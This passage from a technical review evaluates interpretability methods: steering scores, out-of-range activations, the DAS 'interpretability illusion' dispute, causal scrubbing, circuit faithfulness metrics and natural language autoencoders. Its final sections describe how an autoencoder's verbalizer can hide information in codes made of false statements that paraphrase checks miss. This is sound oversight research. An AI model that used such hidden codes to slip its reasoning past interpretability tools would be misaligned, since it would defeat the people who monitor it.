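averaged over prompts. If the explanation has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.005 after the ordinary one, the difference is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. An explanation that is probable after any text gains nothing, because the second term cancels the first.

Strong steering can make this test too easy. If researchers push the model hard enough in almost any direction, it produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and a short phrase will describe them well, even if the direction plays no meaningful role in the model's normal use. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's steered and normal output distributions. For each feature, they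 adjust the push until this divergence is within about 10% of the target.

They also ran two controls at the same strength, one with random directions in place of SAE features and one with explanations shuffled between features. Real features with their own explanations scored higher than both. Matching strength by effect on the output is better than matching by the length of the added vector, because a random direction of equal length may hardly change the output and would then look unexplainable only because its effect was so small.

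In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. One such feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern. However, the explainer wrote a separate explanation for each score, one from activating texts and the other from the tokens that the intervention made more likely. The comparison therefore shows that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs, but not that an explanation of a feature's inputs predicts its effects badly.

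Scores were also much lower in early layers. The model wrote at most eight new tokens per prompt, and a feature far from the output may matter in ways that do not show up as a theme in eight tokens.

### Values the model never produces

Steering obviously pushes activations to unusual values, but swapping can do so too, even though each swapped value comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose that a model's natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. One input gives the activation $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

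$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

Both numbers are normal, but the model never produces them together. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three common methods, including DAS and SAE reconstruction. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Intervening on a component can produce an activation that does not normally occur in the model. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But if the unusual activation sets off a computation that the model does not normally perform, the intervention may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

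### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues' small network shows how that can happen. Let the current input be 1 and the other input 5, so the hidden units are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Swapping $h_3$ gives an output of 5, as it should. Now swap along the direction

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1, 0)$$

which mixes the disconnected unit $h_1$ with the dormant unit $h_2$. The two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and adding that amount of $v$ to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$. The swap looks like a complete success, although $h_1$ never affects the output and $h_2$ is zero on every real input. The difference between the inputs comes from $h_1$, and the effect on the output comes from $h_2$.

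The researchers argue that DAS finds directions like this in GPT-2. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to the "Mary and John" task. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after the layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation ignores: for the MLP, the part that its output matrix maps to zero, and for the residual stream, the part that three key attention heads do not read. The table shows the average percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

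| What the researchers swapped | Log-odds removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, and swapping the entire MLP has no useful effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an "interpretability illusion". They found an even stronger such direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that DAS can find these directions even when the layer has learned nothing relevant.

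Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, reproduced the main numbers but rejected the word "illusion". They point out that a correct direction can fail the removal test. In the small network, $h_3$ is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the part that the output weights map to zero leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

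This figure assumes that the shortened vector is not rescaled. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Their broader point still holds, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true direction does. The removal test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has hundreds of outputs instead of one, but the failed swap of the whole MLP is stronger evidence.

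Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to a failure to find anything. They distrust the log-odds measure because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half the log-odds without changing any answers. That is true, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on these prompts. Removing 46.7% of those log-odds would leave about 6 to 1, which is a real change in confidence. A partial effect like this is also what one would expect from a component that shares its function with others.

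Their criticism of a second experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change a single fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on one pair of facts may only produce that answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model stores locations. This criticism does not apply to the "Mary and John" directions, because the researchers tested them on new names and sentence templates.

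The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues treat such directions as real facts about representations that many units share. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, and that a swap along one direction separates them. But they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating components. The unnatural activation seems decisive to me for a claim about how the model normally works. The swap in the small network works only by setting $h_2$ to 2, which no input does. This example and Grant and colleagues' proof both show that interchange interventions can create activations that no input produces, contrary to what Wu and colleagues say.

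### Checking for unnatural routes

Measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones might catch these cases. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts but can activate when an intervention produces unusual activations. The researchers switched them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

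Two common distance measures did poorly. On a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", their AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other interventions were.

Liu and Chen instead examine what happens after the intervention by rerunning the model with each later MLP neuron held within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This identified the planted pathways well (AUROC of 0.82 or more) when the pathways drove individual neurons out of range. It did much worse on the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, so an intervention can pass this check and still work through an unnatural route.

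Trained interventions were especially likely to use the pathways. When the pathways were easily detected, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the same task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activations in later layers while training the intervention reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. Grant and colleagues had earlier proposed penalizing unnatural activations at the point of intervention, which reduced divergence from natural activations in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering DAS's accuracy.

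In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neuron activity outside its natural range. This does not refute Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where the earlier paper had recommended looking. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was less reassuring. When the researchers prevented DAS from using the direction that normally carries the information, about 30% of its remaining successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity.

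## Testing explanations of a whole mechanism

An explanation of a mechanism describes how several components work together. It might describe one group of attention heads that finds the repeated name in a sentence, a second that passes on its position, and a third that copies the other name. Each description could pass the tests for single components even if the groups don't work together as described. Researchers test the whole explanation in two main ways. They swap activations and check whether the effect on the model's output matches the proposed algorithm, or they disable everything the explanation leaves out and measure how well the model still performs.

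### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a graph of variables, assigns each variable to a part of the network, and defines a map from that part's activations to the variable's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching activations affects the network's output.

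Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that illustrates the procedure. A small network reads four inputs and answers "true" if the left pair and the right pair both match, or if neither does. One proposed algorithm computes a variable $L$ for whether the left pair matches and a variable $R$ for whether the right pair matches, then checks whether $L$ and $R$ are equal. With single numbers as inputs, the test goes like this:

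1. Run the network on (5, 5, 2, 7). Here $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on (3, 8, 4, 4), where $L$ is false, and record the activations assigned to $L$.
3. Run it on the first input again with the recorded activations in place. In the algorithm, $L$ and $R$ are now both false, so the network should answer "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be used for a whole algorithm as well as for single components. It is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A test of a whole algorithm can also swap several variables at once, taking each value from a different input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partly correct explanations hard to assess. IIA gives partial credit, but on a true-or-false task a score of 50% may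 be no better than guessing.

Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, but in practice IIA tests only the parts that the researcher has assigned to a variable.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also tests the parts of a model that an explanation leaves out. If an explanation treats an activation as irrelevant, replacing it with the activation from any other input should not worsen the model's performance. If only one property of the input matters to a component, replacing its activation with one from any input that shares that property should not worsen performance either. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation allows at the same time.

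Suppose a model reads three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either is. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

1. D should be true, so it picks a random input for which D is also true, such as (8, 0, 4).
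2. For A, it picks an input whose first number is above 3, like the 8. For B, it picks one whose second number is not, like the 0. C gets its activation from any input at all.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A come from yet another random input.

The score compares the model's loss, a measure of its errors, before and after these replacements:

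$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are in random order. If the replacements leave the loss unchanged, the score is 100%.

Redwood's researchers tried the method on a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that three attention heads carry the important information. Two check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The explanation recovered 88% of performance when they added a claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third head, and only 72% when they added both.

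The more detailed explanation scored lower because it allows more replacements. The full version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between explanations with different amounts of detail. An explanation that treats the whole model as one unit that outputs the right answer would recover 100% without explaining how the model works.

The method was more useful for finding what an explanation lacked. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". The simplest account of how they work recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account, partly to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

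A wrong explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method can't detect that the explanation names the wrong one. Ignoring a correlation can even raise the score. Suppose two components each add an error with a variance of 1, and the errors are always identical. Their sum has a variance of 4. If the explanation treats the components as unrelated, scrubbing takes their activations from different inputs and the variance of the sum falls to 2, so the scrubbed model may perform better than it should. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add to the explanation whichever detail changes the result most.

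Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, later wrote in a comment that it was "moderately annoying to implement" and made explanations look bad because, in his view, they were bad. The method's negative results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. A reply to his comment points out that some explanations of toy models, including one for modular arithmetic, did well on the test.

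### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Most work on circuits uses a simpler test, which ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the remaining performance. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied it to GPT-2 on the "Mary and John" task, called indirect object identification (IOI), and defined three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average performance when only $C$ is intact; $\setminus$ means "without".

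- A circuit is *faithful* if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is *complete* if $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage.
- It is *minimal* if, for every component $v$, there is some subset $K$ of the rest of the circuit for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so that every component matters in some condition.

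A network small enough to check by hand shows why faithfulness is not enough. It computes the XOR of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, with four hidden neurons, where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$h_1=[A+B]_+,\quad h_2=[A+B-1]_+,\quad h_3=[A-B]_+,\quad h_4=[B-A]_+$$

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$$

The network answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5.

| $A$, $B$ | Full network ($y$) | Only $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Only $h_3$ and $h_4$ |
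|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer on every input, so both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they support different explanations. The first pair computes "$A$ or $B$, but not both", and the second computes "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$".

The first circuit fails the completeness test. If $K$ contains $h_1$ and $h_2$, removing it from that circuit leaves no neurons, and accuracy falls to 50%. Removing the same neurons from the full network leaves $h_3$ and $h_4$, and accuracy stays at 100%. Only the circuit with all four neurons is complete. It is also minimal. Removing $h_1$ alone changes no answers, but removing it once $h_3$ and $h_4$ are gone lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

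The GPT-2 circuit achieved 87% of the full model's log-odds for the right name, 3.10 out of 3.56. When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name, the log-odds fell only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit and looked for further gaps between the circuit and the full model. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads revealed none. But a search that chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original log-odds. Each extra head doubles the number of subsets, so no one can check them all, and a circuit may look complete only because the search was too weak to find its gaps.

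### How many explanations pass

The XOR network above has two circuits by design, but Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. All 85 circuits described earlier computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and all 159 placements of candidate algorithms had an IIA of 1. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their main experiment had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

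They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The full network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain even one.

Swapping activations can rule out some of these explanations. In the hand-built network, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are never active together, so "$h_3$ or $h_4$" and "exactly one of $h_3$ and $h_4$" describe the second circuit equally well on every input. If a researcher takes $h_3$ from the input (1, 0) and $h_4$ from (0, 1), both are active and the circuit outputs 1, which fits only "$h_3$ or $h_4$". But no real input produces this combination, so the earlier objection to unnatural activations applies here.

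In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, yet both were 100% accurate. When they ran 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

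Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit. Their evidence is good, but the circuits are less separate than the 4.1% overlap suggests. The circuits share about twice as many connections as the 46 or so expected from two random sets of the same sizes. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 also cuts accuracy to 46%, although 93% of the second circuit's connections remain. In the hand-built network, by contrast, either half still works when the other is removed.

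Some shared connections seem to matter a lot. Three of them, which form a path from the input to the output, reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find good circuits without the three connections when they split the task by the order of the names. But within each half, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by copying the name from that position without working out which name is repeated.

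### When the map does the work

So far, the network has limited which algorithms can fit. Sutter and colleagues prove that this limit disappears if the map from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for the task then fits any network perfectly, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
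- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the map identify the input from the activations and look up the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of values back into an activation. The third condition guarantees that some activation produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and a sufficiently complex map can output it. The map itself can therefore implement the algorithm, even if the network does not use it.

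This also happens in practice. The researchers trained maps of different complexity to match Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters to an IOI algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. With the most complex maps, IIA was close to 100% even for models with random weights. IIA was also high for trained models too small to learn the task, so the problem extends beyond networks that meet the fifth condition.

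The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on new data. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is a useful control because a map that has memorised particular names will fail.

As a remedy, Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps when there is reason to believe that the model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, while that of the most complex map was near 100% throughout. They find this pattern intuitively convincing but can't justify the restriction formally. The IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, and linear maps will miss any concept that the model encodes non-linearly. Without a good reason to assume linearity, researchers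 have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

The restriction also matters for benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared ways of locating an algorithm's variables in language models. The linear method DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components in a competition on the same benchmark. Some of that gain may come from better access to what the model represents, and some from the map itself. A randomly initialised model would be a good baseline for separating the two effects.

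### How the ablation changes the score

Circuit tests do not need such a map, but they need a way to disable the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices involved in doing this. For example, a researcher can ablate whole components or single connections, at every token or only at some, and can replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another input. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same choices.

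Researchers retested the GPT-2 circuit that had originally scored 87% and found that its score could exceed 100% or fall below 0% under other reasonable choices of test method. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating at every token lowered it. The version that best matched the original explanation, which ablated separate connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

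The score even depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's log-odds are 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.6. Both average 2.05, so the circuit scores 100% if the researcher averages first. If the researcher instead calculates a percentage for each prompt, the scores are 87.5% and 600%, which average to 344%. For the real circuit, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can therefore look good even when the circuit matches the model poorly on many individual prompts.

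Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything, so the circuit must include the parts that determine the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages preserves whatever is common to all the prompts, so the circuit only has to choose between names. The two methods call for different circuits, and neither is wrong. In a tiny model built from a known program, whether one connection belonged in the correct circuit depended on the choice of ablation.

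More recent work by Chen and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections that have little effect, to find circuits for the IOI task. The circuits had 353 connections on average when ACDC replaced activations with those from other inputs, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. With either type of replacement, changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads in a layer also produced different circuits.

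When researchers test the circuits that such algorithms find, they often keep all of a component's outgoing connections even if the circuit includes only one of them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high score can therefore depend mostly on connections that the explanation leaves out.

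### Benchmarks and statistical tests

One response has been to measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes rather than rely on a single score. *MIB*'s circuit track does this and takes the area under the resulting curve. This prevents a method from winning because of one lucky size, but the result still depends on the ablation. The curve may also not be smooth. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the error for one prompt was 0.267 with 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. The paper discusses whether the cause is division by a very small number, as with the 600% above.

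In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They tested six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. They also report that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits made little difference to how well those circuits approximated the model.

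Passing these tests on one dataset may not be enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. It repeats the search on resampled data, then measures how much the circuits overlap and how much their errors vary. The choice of prompts can matter even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on a GPT-2 circuit found on IOI prompts where the correct answer is the first of the two names. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on prompts where the correct answer is the second name.

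In the 2025 competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. These steps make circuits more reproducible, but they can't show that a circuit is the only one. *Position* (2026) therefore asks researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Claims based on activation patching assume, for example, that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the intervention does not activate a dormant one.

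### When several explanations can coexist

Haklay and colleagues note that equally valid explanations may differ in their level of abstraction, so two explanations that pass the same test may be compatible. In the matching-pairs task, one algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another computes only whether the left pair matches and does everything else in a single step. A network that implements the first also implements the second, which is the same explanation in less detail.

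This defence does not apply to the explanations Méloux and colleagues compared, which deliberately had the same purpose and level of detail. In the hand-built XOR network, the two explanations also conflict if each is meant as the whole mechanism. If the network relied only on $h_1$ and $h_2$, or only on $h_3$ and $h_4$, removing that pair would break it, but removing either pair changes none of its answers. The network computes XOR in two ways, and an explanation has to include both to predict the effects of damage.

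The defence is stronger when explanations that look different make the same predictions under intervention. Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia models, using groups of words that differed in frequency. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but circuits found on one group generally worked on the others, and swapping activations between groups had the expected effect. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

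The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In the six models where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found different circuits with different functions. The result for rare and common words is therefore good evidence of one copying mechanism at the level of whole components, although the models might treat the two kinds of words differently at a finer level.

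Any one of the interchangeable circuits may be enough for someone who wants to know how the model copies words, but someone who wants to stop the copying needs to know about all of them, because disabling one may leave another intact. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit but can leave out the alternatives.

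## Rebuilding the internal state from the explanation

Researchers can test a claim about a feature or a circuit on thousands of texts, but a content claim concerns a single activation, so there is much less to test it against. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, test the explanation against the activation itself. A verbalizer turns the activation into a short English text, a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, and the score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Anthropic's announcement presents this comparison as a substitute for checking the explanation directly.

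### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one special token in that prompt. It then writes four or five short snippets as its explanation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation on the last token into the reconstruction.

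If $h$ is the real activation, $\bar h$ the mean activation, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, the loss and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Suppose the activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the real activations. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

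Plain copies of the subject model did not work, because the verbalizer had never encountered an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text that broke off at a random point and asked it what a language model would be thinking about there. They then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

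They then trained the two models together. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce explanations like those that gave the best reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the new explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

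The score is attractive because it needs no labels. Earlier methods trained models to answer questions about activations, which required examples with known answers. An NLA can learn from any text, and every explanation gets a score. The explanations can also include information that nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and the researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

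### What a high score allows

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They expected that training might go wrong because the verbalizer wrote in a code that only the reconstructor could decode, or because it copied out the input. Some early runs without the warm start did produce garbled text while the FVE rose.

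An explanation can score surprisingly well by copying the input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the input instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbalizer received 12 consecutive activations. That verbalizer's longest quotations from the input averaged 11.2 consecutive tokens, versus 2.8 for an ordinary NLA.

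Zero is therefore a poor baseline for the FVE. An NLA that scores 0.7 may do only slightly better than a reconstructor that reads the last few words of the text, although scores for different subject models and layers are not directly comparable. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem at present, because their NLA still did well on their other tests. In some of these tests, Qwen3-8B judged a writer's native language or the period of a book more accurately from the explanations than from the text. But the copying baseline takes little work and would be worth reporting next to any FVE.

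### Anthropic's checks

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French caused only small drops that did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or compressing an explanation to a few sentences caused larger drops, but these edits also remove information. The researchers concluded they had little evidence of a code.

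Claude Haiku 4.5 split the explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into individual claims and checked each one against the input text. Claims about the general theme were correct about 64% of the time, claims about named entities 28% and claims about details 24%. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean history named a particular set of royal records that the passage never mentions. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

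If a claim reflects what is in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

The researchers also explained the activations on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes when reading explanations and give little weight to a detail that appears only once. This is sensible, but the same verbalizer produces all ten explanations, so its systematic errors will recur too.

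The last check was an intervention. In the couplet about the man who grabbed a carrot, the researchers edited the explanation at the line break so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

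Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original setup through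 Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments support the main theme of an explanation, but they provide little evidence for or against the many specific claims around it, such as the white jacket in the carrot example.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the specific claims directly, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit changed one claim in an explanation to a false alternative, left everything else as it was, and ran the reconstructor again. Dingeto's score is based on the cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed activations, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. If $z'$ is the explanation with one claim changed, the claim counts as "grounded" when

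$$\text{score}(z) - \text{score}(z') > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. For example, suppose an explanation scores 0.84 and mentions an event at Cornell. If changing "Cornell" to "Loyola" lowers the score to 0.83, the claim is not grounded at any of the thresholds Dingeto used.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but few of their specific claims mattered to the reconstruction. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text.

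The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar test recovered the topic only 28% of the time when the activation was known to encode it. Many of the details may also be missing from the activation. Simple linear probes, which try to read information directly from the activation, were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If the details are missing, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed descriptions has to get them from somewhere other than the activation.

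Dingeto's result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that true claims matter more than false ones, because that finding is an average over many claims. The averages for true and false claims can differ even if most individual details have almost no effect on the score.

### Codes made of false statements

The reconstruction can also depend heavily on a false claim. Dingeto built texts by filling in the blanks of a template, so every fact was known, then trained small NLAs on the activations of a model processing those texts. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. For example, the verbalizer might write "the cart was red" whenever the seller in the text is a baker, whatever the colour of the cart. This would mislead a reader about the cart, but the reconstructor can learn that "red" means a baker and use that to rebuild the activation. In one run,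 the statements used as a code in this way were about a blank that came later in the text than the point where Dingeto had read the activation, so the activation could not have contained the answer.

To expose these codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. The share of grounded claims in the blanks that carried codes fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still affected the new reconstructor's output, so the drop was not simply because it was worse at using explanations.

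Paraphrasing would probably miss a code made of false statements, because rewording "the cart was red" or translating it into French keeps the claim intact. Anthropic's rewriting tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or the order of the snippets, but not against this kind.

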